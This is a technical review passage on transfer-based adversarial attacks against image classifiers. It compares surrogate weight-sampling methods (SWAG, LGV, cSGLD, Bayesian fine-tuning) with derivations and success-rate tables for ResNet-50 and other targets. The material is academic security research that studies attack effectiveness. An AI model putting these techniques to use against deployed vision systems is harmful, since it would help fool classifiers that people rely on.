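The difference can be large for a single component. Together, the components raised the L∞ success rate by 10.5 points on ResNet-50 and 13.1 points on Inception-v3. If gains were exactly proportional to variance, a component with 20% of the variance would contribute about 2.1 points on ResNet-50. On Inception-v3, it would contribute about 0.3 points if all 39 possible components contributed equally.

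A plausible explanation is that the largest weight movements during training resemble the differences between two ResNet-50s, while the differences from a network with another architecture are not particularly related to those movements. For such a target, the number of different directions may matter more than how far the weights move along each one. This would put SWAG with K = 20 at a disadvantage, because it keeps the correlations from only the last 20 checkpoints.

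### Moving the deviations to another network

The deviations also help when an attacker adds them to a different network. Gubri and colleagues collected checkpoints from a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and subtracted the checkpoints' average from each one. They added the resulting deviations to the first network's averaged weights and, separately, to its original weights.

| Centre | Deviations | Average gain over isotropic noise at the same centre |
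|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | from the same run | 16.1 points |
| Averaged weights | from another run | 8.6 points |
| Original weights | from another run, multiplied by 0.5 | 10.0 points |

With the original weights as the centre, replacing isotropic noise with the moved deviations raised the L∞ attack's success rate from 60.8% to 73.3% on ResNet-50 and from 6.8% to 9.6% on Inception-v3.

Scaling down the deviations was essential, because at full size they lowered success by 32.8 points on average compared with half size. The best σ for isotropic noise was likewise half as large around the original weights as around the averaged weights, where the loss is flatter.

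It is surprising that the moved deviations help at all, because the units in a layer have no fixed order and two independent training runs usually arrange them differently. The 17th filter may detect an edge in one network and a patch of colour in the other, so a correlation between two particular weights in one network should mean little in the other.

Some features of the deviations do not depend on this order. For example, some layers may move more than others, or the scales and shifts of batch normalization may move by different amounts from the convolutional weights. Correlations shared by a whole layer could also be unaffected by the order. Gubri and colleagues conclude that the subspace has generic properties that improve transfer, but do not identify them.

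### Diagonal or low-rank covariance

Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with these experiments. They added SWAG to their fine-tuned surrogate and found "little difference in success rate" between a diagonal covariance and a diagonal plus low-rank one, so they used the diagonal form throughout for simplicity. They report this in a single sentence, without giving the size of the difference or the targets on which they measured it.

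Their follow-up paper gives a formula that covers all the Gaussian surrogates discussed so far. Li and colleagues write the covariance as

$$\Sigma=\alpha\,(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})+\beta I .$$

Setting α = 0 leaves isotropic noise, while α = ½ and β = 0 give standard SWAG. The first paper dropped the low-rank part but kept a little isotropic noise (σ = 0.002).

Both findings can be correct because the two groups made different comparisons. Gubri and colleagues compared isotropic noise with weights from the subspace, while Li and colleagues compared two covariances that both give each weight its own variance. Neither group tested the switch from isotropic to diagonal noise on its own. If most of the benefit comes from that switch, checkpoints should clearly beat isotropic noise, and adding the low-rank part to a diagonal covariance should change little.

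The moved deviations indirectly support this explanation. The checkpoints beat isotropic noise by 16.1 points, and the moved deviations kept 8.6 of those points, even though most correlations between individual weights should have lost their meaning in the new network. Differences in spread between layers or types of weight would survive the move, and a diagonal covariance captures them too. Attributing the 8.6 points to these differences is an inference, because the moved deviations also kept any correlations that do not depend on the order of the units.

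The other 7.5 points depend on using the deviations with the network that produced them. A diagonal covariance can keep part of this advantage because it retains the spread of each weight, but it loses the correlations between weights. It also produces very different networks. If all the weights of a ResNet-50 had equal variance, a diagonal sample would have less than a millionth of its squared length in any given 20-dimensional subspace. Correlations should therefore have made some difference in the experiments of Li and colleagues, unless something else hid the effect.

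Two features of the surrogate may have limited how much the low-rank part of the covariance could help. First, with the diagonal covariance, its adversarial examples already fooled five of the ten ImageNet targets more than 97% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement on those targets. There was more room on Inception-v3, where the rate was about 73%. Second, the fine-tuning trains the network to tolerate changes to its weights. If the loss is nearly flat in every direction, it matters less whether a sample follows the correlations between weights. In the earlier example, changing the two weights independently would do little harm if the output no longer depended strongly on their sum.

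Neither group reports a direct test, which would fit a diagonal Gaussian to the 40 *LGV* checkpoints and compare its samples with isotropic noise and with samples from the subspace, all at the same average distance from the centre. If the diagonal samples did nearly as well as those from the subspace, the spread of individual weights would explain most of the gain. If they did no better than isotropic noise, the correlations between weights would explain most of it.

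## Sampling several solutions in one training run

SWAG describes the weights around one solution, but independent training runs usually end in different ones. Cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD) collects weight samples around several solutions in a single run. It repeatedly raises the learning rate to leave one solution, then lowers it to settle into the next. Gubri and colleagues made it the main method of their 2020 paper.

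### Langevin sampling

Let U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ), so that the posterior is proportional to e^(−U). For a network trained with weight decay, U is the training loss multiplied by the number of training images N. Langevin sampling repeats the step

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-h\,\nabla U(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2h}\;z_k,\qquad z_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where h is the step size. The gradient pulls the weights towards low values of U, and the noise pushes them away again. In a steep direction the pull is strong and the weights stay close to the minimum, while in a flat direction they wander further. After many steps, the share of time they spend in a region approaches the region's posterior probability, apart from an error that depends on h.

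The noise has to be proportional to √h, where h is the step size. Over n steps, the gradient moves the weights by an amount proportional to nh, and the noise adds a variance of 2nh. Taking twice as many steps of half the size leaves both unchanged. If the noise were proportional to h instead, its total variance would be proportional to nh². For a fixed nh, this variance would shrink with the step size, and the weights would settle at the minimum.

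Computing ∇U exactly takes a full pass over the training data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, instead estimates it from a random batch, as SGD does. This estimate is noisy, but *A Divergence Bound for Hybrids of MCMC and Variational Inference* (2017) notes that the variance of its noise is of order h², while the variance of the noise that SGLD deliberately adds is of order h. The added noise therefore dominates when the step size h is small.

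Suppose a model has a single weight with U(θ) = θ²/2, so the posterior has variance 1, and the batch gradient has variance 4. With step size h, the weight's long-run variance is (2 + 4h)/(2 − h) under SGLD and 4h/(2 − h) under SGD without added noise.

| Step size h | Variance with SGLD | Variance with SGD | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 1 |
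| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 1 |

As the steps shrink, SGLD approaches the posterior, while SGD collapses onto the minimum.

An exact sampler would also accept or reject each step with a probability calculated from all the training data, but SGLD skips this test. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, proved that SGLD's averages still converge to the right values if the step size falls towards zero at a suitable rate. Convergence is slow. Even with the best step-size schedule, the mean squared error after m steps falls as m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps.

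*(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) observes that, in practice, people usually stop reducing the step size. Some error then remains however long the run lasts. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) proves that this error is proportional to h for a version with adaptive steps. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) bounds the distance between the sampled distribution and the posterior. The 2025 proof requires U to have four continuous derivatives. Networks such as ResNet-50 don't satisfy this, because their activation function has a kink at zero.

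A bigger problem for a transfer attacker is that small steps rarely move the weights over the barriers between solutions, so a run with a small step size may stay near the first solution it finds.

### Learning-rate cycles

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, addressed this by varying the step size in cycles. With K steps in M cycles, each cycle has L = ⌈K/M⌉ steps, and the step size follows half a cosine wave from h₀ down to almost zero:

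$$h_k=\frac{h_0}{2}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,\big((k-1)\bmod L\big)}{L}\right)+1\right].$$

Each cycle has two phases:

- **Exploration:** The steps are large and there is no added noise, so this is ordinary SGD. The large steps take the weights away from the previous solution, and the falling learning rate brings them into a new one. The run keeps no samples from this phase.
- **Sampling:** The steps are small, and each one includes the Langevin noise. The run saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals.

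Deep-learning software averages the loss over images, so its learning rate is η = Nh, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(2η/N) per weight. On CIFAR-10, where N is 50,000, Gubri and colleagues began the sampling phase at a learning rate of about 0.012. At the standard noise scale, each step would add noise of about 0.0007 to every weight.

Gubri and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 |
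|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 5 | 6 |
| Epochs per cycle | 45 | 50 |
| Epochs with added noise per cycle | 3 | 5 |
| Samples per cycle | 3 | 5 |
| Learning rate at the start of a cycle | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total samples | 15 | 30 |
| Total epochs | 225 | 300 |

On ImageNet, each cycle has 42 epochs (passes over the training data) of exploration and three of sampling, and the run saves one sample after each sampling epoch. The 15 samples take 225 epochs, or 15 each, whereas one ordinary ResNet-50 in these experiments took 130. Adding the noise increases the computation per epoch by only about 0.015%. The samples also shouldn't need the batch-normalization refresh that SWAG requires, because training updates the running averages as the weights move.

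The result is still only a rough approximation to the posterior. Every cycle contributes the same number of samples, even if the posterior assigns far more probability to one solution than to another. Each cycle also starts from the last one's final weights, so the solutions, unlike those of a deep ensemble, are not independent. However, Zhang and colleagues found evidence that different cycles reach different solutions. In Izmailov and colleagues' tests, a cyclical sampler's predictions were also slightly closer to the posterior's than a deep ensemble's were.

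### Algorithm 1

Gubri and colleagues' Algorithm 1 is the cycling version of I-FGSM: it shuffles the samples once and then uses one per step, which approximates the posterior-predictive objective. With A surrogate architectures, each with S weight samples, step t takes one sample from each architecture and averages the gradients of their losses:

$$g_t=\frac1A\sum_{a=1}^{A}\nabla_x L\big(x_t,y;\theta^{a}_{t\bmod S}\big).$$

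The attack then moves the image by a step of size α in the direction of g_t and projects it back into the perturbation budget. The algorithm printed in the paper adds αg_t without normalizing g_t. Gubri's doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (2023), restates the algorithm with the normalization that the attack uses. An L∞ attack adds α sign(g_t), and an L2 attack adds αg_t/‖g_t‖₂.

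Over 50 steps, the attack uses five of the 15 ImageNet samples four times each and the other ten three times each. With several architectures, networks with large gradients have more influence on the average, because the attack normalizes after averaging.

### New solutions and extra samples around one solution

cSGLD adds two kinds of variety: differences between cycles and differences between the samples of one cycle. To separate them, Gubri and colleagues added the samples to the surrogate one at a time and measured how often an L∞ I-FGSM attack fooled another network of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 76.58% in the first cycle to 81.56% at the start of the second, and then to 87.20% by the end of the second. These figures come from a single attack run.

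The first sample from the second solution added 5.0 points, and the later samples from that solution added another 5.6. The later samples also increased the second solution's share of the gradients. At the start of the second cycle, the surrogate had five samples from the first solution and one from the second, so the second supplied only eight or nine of the 50 gradients. By the end of the cycle, it supplied 25. Some of the 5.6 points probably came from giving the two solutions equal weight, which the attacker could have done with one sample from each.

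In a separate experiment that supports this, Gubri and colleagues trained ten surrogates on CIFAR-10, each with five cycles, and saved between one and ten samples per cycle. The L∞ success rate stayed between 91.75% and 93.5%, and the L2 rate between 91.0% and 93.0%. Each extra sample added one epoch to every cycle, so going from one sample to ten lengthened training from 240 epochs to 285. One sample per cycle already gave all five solutions equal weight, and further samples could add only local variety.

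The number of cycles mattered more than the number of samples per cycle. In an 18-cycle run, success rose clearly over the first five cycles and levelled off after eight. Gubri concludes that cSGLD's gains come mainly from the restarts and only marginally from exploring around each solution. Success rates in the samples-per-cycle experiment were already above 91%, which left little room for improvement, so the results may understate the value of local samples for harder targets.

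Local variety can still help. SWAG samples around a single solution, yet it reached 92.38% in the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, about the same as cSGLD with the same amount of training. The averaged weights alone reached 70.52%, so sampling around them added almost 22 points. SWAG's checkpoints came from 140 epochs at a constant learning rate, whereas cSGLD's samples within a cycle come from five epochs in which the learning rate falls to almost zero. cSGLD's local samples may be too similar to one another to help much.

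Gubri and colleagues found that transfer on ImageNet improved mainly through sampling from several solutions. Fast Geometric Ensembling and SWAG, which stay around one solution, were not competitive on that dataset. Fast Geometric Ensembling saves networks during short learning-rate cycles of two to four epochs, which keep it close to its starting point. With enough training, it beat cSGLD on CIFAR-10. Gubri and colleagues suggest that different solutions are less well connected on larger datasets, so a search around one of them covers less of what the others have learned.

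The results also raise doubts about how much the Langevin noise contributes. Snapshot ensembles, which cSGLD builds on, use similar learning-rate cycles but save one network per cycle and add no noise. On ImageNet, both snapshot ensembles and cSGLD did better than SWAG. Together with the small effect of extra samples, this suggests that most of cSGLD's advantage comes from the learning-rate schedule rather than the noise.

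### The claim that posterior gradients cancel

If averaging over the posterior removed the gradient, an attacker who averaged over posterior samples would have no direction to follow. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved a result of this kind. Their theorem states that

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\big]=0$$

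for almost every image x that the data distribution can produce. It depends on these conditions:

- The networks are large enough to represent any function the proof needs.
- Training has fully converged, and the amount of training data is unlimited.
- The possible images form a smooth surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all pixel values.
- The average is over the true posterior.
- The prior is uninformative, for example uniform or a very wide Gaussian.

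The proof first shows that any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to the data manifold, because under these conditions every network has zero loss on the whole manifold and so the loss doesn't change along it. It then shows that for every network with a perpendicular gradient v at an image, another network makes the same predictions on the manifold but has gradient −v. The two networks fit the data equally well and have the same prior probability, so they have equal posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

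Gradients should be small under these conditions for a simpler reason than averaging. The cross-entropy loss used in classification cannot be negative, so if a network's loss is smooth and exactly zero at an image, that image is a minimum of the loss and the gradient there is zero. Each network's gradient would then be zero without any cancellation between networks.

Carbone and colleagues tested the theorem on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small clothing images). They sampled networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. The gradients of single networks were far from zero in the examples they plotted, while the averaged gradients settled around zero with about 100 samples. They then attacked the averaged prediction of 250 samples, changing each pixel value by at most 0.1. On MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy was 96.0% under FGSM but 85.0% under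 random changes of the same size.

The gradient attack did worse than random changes, which is odd. The 96.0% is close to the networks' accuracy of about 95% on unmodified images, as expected if many gradients were numerically zero and the attack left those images unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gradients cancelled or were already too small to use.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a later version of the work, gives a proof based on infinitely wide networks, in which the average gradient vanishes even though each sampled network is vulnerable. It also reports robustness to gradient-free attacks, which numerically zero gradients could not explain. The experiments again used only MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a synthetic dataset.

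### Counting vanished gradients

Gubri and colleagues tested the objection by counting vanished gradients before and after averaging. They computed the gradients of 15 networks on 10,000 unmodified test images and treated a gradient as vanished if its L2 norm was below 10⁻⁸. If cancellation made gradients vanish, few would vanish in single networks and many would vanish in the average.

| Dataset and network | Surrogate | Vanished in single networks | Vanished after averaging |
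|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | cSGLD | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ordinary training | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | cSGLD | 3.04% | 2.52% |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | variational inference | 2.79% | 2.08% |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | ordinary training | 59.15% | 63.96% |
| MNIST, small fully connected | cSGLD | 4.63% | 4.71% |
| MNIST, small fully connected | variational inference | 60.61% | 82.00% |
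| MNIST, small fully connected | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.61% | 85.62% |
| MNIST, small fully connected | ordinary training | 77.56% | 79.88% |

Averaging made almost no difference to how often cSGLD's gradients vanished, and on CIFAR-10 they vanished far less often than those of ordinary networks. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest approximation to the true posterior in the comparison, most gradients had vanished before any averaging. Only variational inference on the small MNIST network showed a large increase in vanished gradients after averaging.

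The count does not rule out partial cancellation, because an averaged gradient could be a thousand times smaller than the individual ones and still exceed 10⁻⁸. But an L∞ attack ignores the gradient's size and needs only a useful sign for each pixel value. Single-step FGSM gives a more direct test because it averages the gradients of all the samples before taking its one step. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ attack using the average gradient of 30 cSGLD samples fooled the target 58.85% of the time, compared with 38.89% for one ordinary network.

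This answers the objection for cSGLD but not for every way of sampling the posterior. In the L∞ attack, examples crafted on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of the small MNIST network fooled another network of the same architecture only 1.24% of the time. Examples crafted on one ordinary network succeeded 58.77% of the time, even though 77.56% of such networks' gradients fell below the threshold. The most faithful posterior samples were a very poor surrogate, and the vanished-gradient counts alone don't explain why.

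### Inflated gains in L2 attacks

The ordinary networks' vanished gradients also make cSGLD look better than it is in some L2 comparisons. A network that is almost certain of the true class has a tiny gradient. In an L∞ attack this hardly matters, because the sign of a tiny number is still usable. An L2 attack divides the gradient by its length, and attack software usually adds a small tolerance τ to avoid dividing by zero:

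$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2+\tau}\right).$$

With τ = 10⁻⁸ and a gradient of length 10⁻¹⁰, each step moves the image by 1% of α. With α = ε/10, fifty such steps cover at most 5% of the budget, unless the gradient grows.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. When the target had the surrogate's architecture, replacing one ordinary network with cSGLD raised I-FGSM's success rate by 15 points in the L∞ attack (from 77.59% to 92.74%) and by 49 points in the L2 attack (from 43.17% to 92.38%). The L2 gain was larger because the ordinary network did much worse in that norm, while cSGLD performed almost equally well in both. A deep ensemble of 15 ordinary networks was also weaker in the L2 attack, with a success rate of 62.08% compared with 97.83% in the L∞ attack.

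Momentum reduces the problem, probably because MI-FGSM rescales each gradient before adding it to the running sum. With momentum, the ordinary network's L2 rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 72.34%, and cSGLD's advantage shrank to 20 points. On ImageNet, where almost no gradients vanished, I-FGSM gained similar amounts in the two norms, 29 points for L2 and 33 for L∞.

The largest gain in the paper, 83.2 points, comes from an L2 attack on MNIST. The surrogate was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, and 90.60% of its gradients vanished after ordinary training. In the L∞ attack with the same surrogate and target, cSGLD gained 19.9 points.

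Gubri and colleagues attribute cSGLD's healthier gradients to fast convergence and warm restarts (jumps back to a high learning rate). Other differences in training may also have contributed. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks used the Adam optimizer and a weight decay of 0.0001, while cSGLD used a weight decay of 0.0003 for the same architecture. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights more, tends to make a network less certain. A fairer L2 baseline would train ordinary networks with the same optimizer and weight decay as cSGLD, or rescale their gradients before the attack applies the tolerance.

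## Fine-tuning a pretrained surrogate for weight sampling

An attacker can start from a pretrained network and train it for a few more epochs so that weights sampled around it also classify well. Li and colleagues introduced this method, called Bayesian fine-tuning, in 2023. In a follow-up that year, Li and colleagues also prepared the network for noise in the images.

### From the average loss to the worst case

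The weight samples again come from the isotropic Gaussian N(ŵ, σ²I), but training now adjusts its centre ŵ. Li and colleagues begin with the goal of maximizing the mean probability of the correct labels, and then minimize the mean loss instead:

$$\min_{\hat w}\;\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(x_i,y_i;\hat w+\Delta w_j),\qquad \Delta w_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here N is the number of training images and M the number of noise vectors.

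This stage is close to variational inference. If σ is fixed and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, the KL term depends on ŵ only through ‖ŵ‖², so it acts as weight decay. Minimizing the mean loss with weight decay therefore finds the best centre for a Gaussian of width σ.

The average needs M gradients for every training batch. To save computation, Li and colleagues replace it with the worst case in a confidence region, the set of weight changes whose probability density q is at least κ:

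$$\min_{\hat w}\;\max_{\Delta w:\,q(\Delta w)\ge\kappa}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i,y_i;\hat w+\Delta w).$$

An isotropic Gaussian's density depends only on the length of Δw, so the region is a ball. With d weights, its radius r satisfies

$$r^2=-2\sigma^2\log\!\big(\kappa\,(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}\big).$$

In the experiments, Li and colleagues set the radius directly, under the name λ, and never specify κ.

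### An upper bound, not a lower one

Li and colleagues justify this replacement by writing that the worst-case loss "bounds the objective from below", but it bounds the mean loss from above. If three sampled networks have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the worst case is 1.0. The wording would be right for probabilities. The same networks assign probabilities of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.37 to the correct label, and the lowest of these is below their mean of 0.64.

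The method needs an upper bound rather than a lower bound, because reducing an upper bound limits how high the mean can be.

But the bound covers only weights inside the ball, and the attack samples almost none of those. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used r = 1. When they attacked the fine-tuned ResNet-50 without SWAG, they used σ = 0.009, which puts the samples about 0.009 × 5,055 ≈ 45.5 from ŵ. The worst loss within distance 1 therefore need not exceed the average loss at distance 45.5.

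Training against a short worst-case step can still plausibly replace training against long random steps, although this does not follow from the bound. The worst-case step follows a steep direction, while most random directions are nearly flat. Based on the curvature that Gubri and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50, random noise with σ = 0.009 raises the loss by an estimated 0.66. A step of length 1 raises it by the same amount if the curvature in its direction is about 1.3. That is about 2,000 times the average over all directions, but Maddox and colleagues measured a curvature of 3,580 in the steepest direction of one of their networks.

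### The training gradient

Write L̄(ŵ) for the average loss on the training images. To first order,

$$\bar L(\hat w+\Delta w)\approx\bar L(\hat w)+\Delta w^{\top}\nabla\bar L(\hat w).$$

Among all vectors of length r, the one that points along the gradient increases the second term most. The worst weight change is therefore

$$\Delta w^*=r\,\frac{\nabla\bar L(\hat w)}{\lVert\nabla\bar L(\hat w)\rVert},$$

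and the worst-case loss is approximately L̄(ŵ) + r‖∇L̄(ŵ)‖. Fine-tuning thus adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. In a sharp valley the gradient grows quickly as the weights move away from the bottom, so the penalty favours flat regions.

The gradient of this penalized loss is

$$\nabla\bar L(\hat w)+H\,\Delta w^*,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. H is far too large to compute, but the product HΔw* is the rate at which the gradient changes along Δw*. Li and colleagues estimate it by computing the gradient a second time at a nearby point:

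$$H\,\Delta w^*\approx\frac1\gamma\Big(\nabla\bar L(\hat w+\gamma\Delta w^*)-\nabla\bar L(\hat w)\Big).$$

The constant γ sets how far along Δw* the nearby point lies.

### Sharpness-aware minimization as a special case

Collecting terms gives the full update direction:

$$g=\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)\nabla\bar L(\hat w)+\frac1\gamma\,\nabla\bar L(\hat w+\gamma\Delta w^*).$$

When γ = 1, the first term disappears and g = ∇L̄(ŵ + Δw*). This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method published in 2020 that moves the weights a distance r in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. SAM was designed to improve networks' accuracy on new data, and the follow-up cites it as evidence that flat minima help with this.

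Li and colleagues used smaller values of γ. In each setting, they computed the second gradient at a distance of 0.1 from ŵ.

| Setting | Radius r | γ | Multiplier of the ordinary gradient | Multiplier of the shifted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, with SWAG | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, without SWAG | 2 | 0.05 | −19 | 20 |
| SAM | any | 1 | 0 | 1 |

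The choice of γ makes no difference when the loss is quadratic, because the gradient then changes at a constant rate, but it matters for other losses. For example, for a single weight with loss w⁴/4, at w = 1 and with r = 1, SAM's update is 2³ = 8, the update with γ = 0.1 is −9 + 10 × 1.1³ = 4.31, and the exact gradient of the penalized loss is 4. Li and colleagues' method stays closer to the penalized loss used in its derivation, while SAM uses the gradient at the full distance r. Li and colleagues do not compare the two methods as surrogates.

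### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues fine-tuned each network for ten epochs, using SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005. The batch size was 128 for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for ImageNet. The learning rate was 0.001 for isotropic noise alone and 0.05 when they also fitted a SWAG Gaussian to the checkpoints. With SWAG, each weight sample combines that Gaussian with a little isotropic noise.

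The table shows I-FGSM's transfer success rate at each stage, under the settings of the earlier noise experiments.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10: average of six targets | ImageNet: ResNet-152 | ImageNet: Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 43.06% | 29.18% | 15.60% |
| Noise, no fine-tuning | 57.36% | 55.62% | 31.04% |
| Noise, after fine-tuning | 78.98% | 90.16% | 51.02% |
| SWAG, after fine-tuning | 83.38% | 97.12% | 73.24% |

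On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate with noise alone by 21.6 points, a larger gain than the noise had produced with the original weights. Fine-tuning also raised the rate for single-step FGSM from 36.22% to 47.00%, and SWAG raised it further to 50.74%.

The fine-tuned network also lost less accuracy when noise was added to its weights. With σ = 0.009, the worst of 100 weight samples classified 91.91% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 90.59% before fine-tuning. The accuracy of the network without noise rose from 91.68% to 92.65%, so the gap between it and the worst sample narrowed from 1.09 to 0.74 percentage points.

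With SWAG, the average attack success rate over ten ImageNet targets reached 91.33%, compared with 27.69% for I-FGSM on the original ResNet-50. All ten targets were convolutional: VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2, SENet-154, ResNeXt-101, WRN-101, PNASNet and MNASNet. Inception-v3 and PNASNet were the hardest to fool, at 73.12% and 77.60%.

The last step in the table combines the effect of SWAG's covariance with the effects of other changes. When Li and colleagues added SWAG, they also moved the centre to the averaged weights, raised the learning rate fifty-fold and reduced σ from 0.009 to 0.002. On CIFAR-10, they also reduced the radius from 2 to 0.2.

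A similar question arises about fine-tuning, since ten more epochs of ordinary training might also have helped. The *LGV* attack is a rough control because it also trains for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.05, but with the ordinary loss. In Li and colleagues' tests, *LGV* reached 79.17% on CIFAR-10 and 72.28% on ImageNet. Their own method scored only 4.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 but 19 points higher on ImageNet, and these gaps reflect all the differences between the two methods.

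### Comparison with cSGLD

Li and colleagues also compared their surrogate with cSGLD, using the ImageNet settings of the 2020 experiments: a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 50 steps of size ε/10.

| Target | cSGLD | Fine-tuned surrogate with SWAG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.71% | 97.14% | 18.4 points |
| ResNeXt-50 | 65.11% | 77.93% | 12.8 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.49% | 80.32% | 18.8 points |
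| MNASNet | 51.81% | 82.15% | 30.3 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.11% | 61.15% | 30.0 points |

The cSGLD figures come from the earlier paper rather than from a run on the same images, so small differences between the two attacks would mean little. But the differences are large, and largest on the two targets that cSGLD fooled least often.

The result complicates the conclusion of the 2020 experiments that good transfer on ImageNet requires several solutions. cSGLD collected samples around five solutions, whereas the fine-tuned surrogate stays around one. Evidently, a wide spread of samples around one solution can improve transfer more than a few samples from each of five. The only single-solution methods compared in 2020 used small learning rates or short cycles, which probably kept their samples too close together.

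Li and colleagues also note that cSGLD supplies a fixed set of networks, while a Gaussian can supply new ones at every step. The 15 cSGLD samples already gave each step a different network from the one before, which limits the benefit of new draws. New draws help more when an attack averages several networks per step.

### Adding noise to the images

The follow-up adds random noise to the image as well as the weights. At each step, the attack raises the average loss

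$$\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S}L(x_t+e_k,y;w_j),$$

where w₁ to w_M are weight samples and e₁ to e_S are noise images. The noise affects only the gradient calculation and does not remain in the adversarial example. Li and colleagues give two reasons for it. Targets may resize or crop an image in different ways before classifying it, and an attack on another network would have produced a different perturbation by the same step.

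This noise works differently from the white noise that Gubri and colleagues added directly to the gradient without success. Averaging over noisy images adds a curvature term for the pixels to the loss, as noise in the weights does for the weights, so the attack avoids narrow peaks.

For the attack without fine-tuning, Li and colleagues set the standard deviation of the image noise to 0.05, or about 13/255, which exceeds the perturbation budget of 8/255. They also tried fitting a Gaussian to the perturbations from successive I-FGSM steps, much as SWAG fits one to training checkpoints. The results below are averages over the follow-up's ten harder target models, which include transformers.

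| Surrogate and noise | Fine-tuning | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | none | 20.47% |
| Isotropic noise in weights and images | none | 45.09% |
| Isotropic noise in weights, fitted noise in images | none | 56.39% |
| SWAG in weights, no noise in images | weights only | 56.06% |
| Isotropic noise in weights and images | weights and images | 65.47% |
| SWAG in weights, isotropic noise in images | weights and images | 75.20% |

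Fitted image noise, used with a network that had no further training, did as well as the full 2023 method with fine-tuning and SWAG. The attacker can therefore skip fine-tuning, but attacking each image then takes more computation.

### Fine-tuning for noisy images

To prepare the network for this attack, the follow-up adds a second worst case to the training objective. Each training image x_i gets its own perturbation

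$$e_i^*=r_x\,\frac{\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y_i;\hat w)}{\lVert\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y_i;\hat w)\rVert},$$

where r_x is the radius for images, and r_w will denote the radius for weights. The update then has three parts: the ordinary gradient, the weight term HΔw*, and an input term that measures how the weight gradient changes as each image moves along e_i*. Li and colleagues estimate the input term in the same way as the weight term, from one more gradient at slightly changed images.

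They varied both radii and measured average success on the same ten targets. For each pair of radii, they tuned the remaining settings on 500 separate images.

| Weight radius r_w | r_x = 0 | r_x = 0.5 | r_x = 1 | r_x = 5 | r_x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.66% | 71.22% | 74.33% | 66.00% | 47.43% |
| 0.1 | 50.74% | 73.19% | 74.08% | 66.14% | 48.23% |
| 0.2 | 51.97% | 73.62% | 74.19% | 66.65% | 49.57% |
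| 0.5 | 54.24% | 73.78% | 75.60% | 67.51% | 49.09% |
| 1 | 55.58% | 72.81% | 75.20% | 65.84% | did not converge |
| 2 | 51.67% | 66.02% | 70.78% | did not converge | did not converge |

The top left cell, which uses neither term, is the missing control for ordinary fine-tuning. Its success rate was 47.66%, compared with 20.47% for the original network. *LGV* reached a similar 45.20% on these targets with five checkpoints per step. Adding the weight term with r_w = 1 raised the rate from 47.66% to 55.58%. Sampling and further training at a high learning rate therefore account for about 27 of the weight-only method's 35-point gain over the original network, and the weight term accounts for about eight.

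The input term had a much larger effect. Alone, with r_x = 1, it raised the success rate from 47.66% to 74.33%. Adding the weight term raised it to 75.20%, a gain of 0.9 points, or 1.3 points at the best weight radius. The table gives one figure per cell and no variation between training runs, so a gain this small could be chance. The effects of the two terms evidently overlap, since the weight term alone added 7.9 points and the input term alone added 26.7, but together they added only 27.5.

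The difference between the two penalties offers a possible explanation. To first order, the weight term penalizes the length of an average gradient, while the input term penalizes an average of lengths:

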